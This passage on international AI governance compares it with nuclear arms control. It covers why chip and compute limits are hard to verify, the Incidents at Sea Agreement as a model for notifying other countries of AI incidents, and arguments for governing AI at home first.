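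Chips are harder to find than uranium because they aren't radioactive. A limit on the number of operations used to train a model would also need regular revision, since better training methods let developers build an equally capable model with fewer operations. Counting chips would do nothing about a model whose weights were already public.

The Partial Test Ban Treaty left out underground explosions, which were the hardest to verify. An AI agreement based on chips might similarly slow the largest training runs but leave smaller ones alone. Verifying it would show only that developers had stayed within a limit, not that their models were safe.

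Nuclear negotiators sometimes managed without inspections. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which restricted dangerous manoeuvres instead of the ships themselves. Klyman and Piliero suggest adapting its notification rules so that countries would tell each other about dangerous AI incidents or the start of large training runs. They also cite as a precedent permissive action links, the coded locks on nuclear weapons, and say the United States shared the technology with the Soviet Union. Hatz cites research by Jeffrey Ding that found more complex nuclear safety technology was harder to share, because each side had to trust the other with sensitive details. A simple incident warning would probably be easier to agree on than joint work on the internals of advanced models.

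LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, consider governing AI at home more urgent than building international frameworks. Starting at home would also help with verification, because a government that doesn't know what its own companies are training can't make reliable declarations to others.
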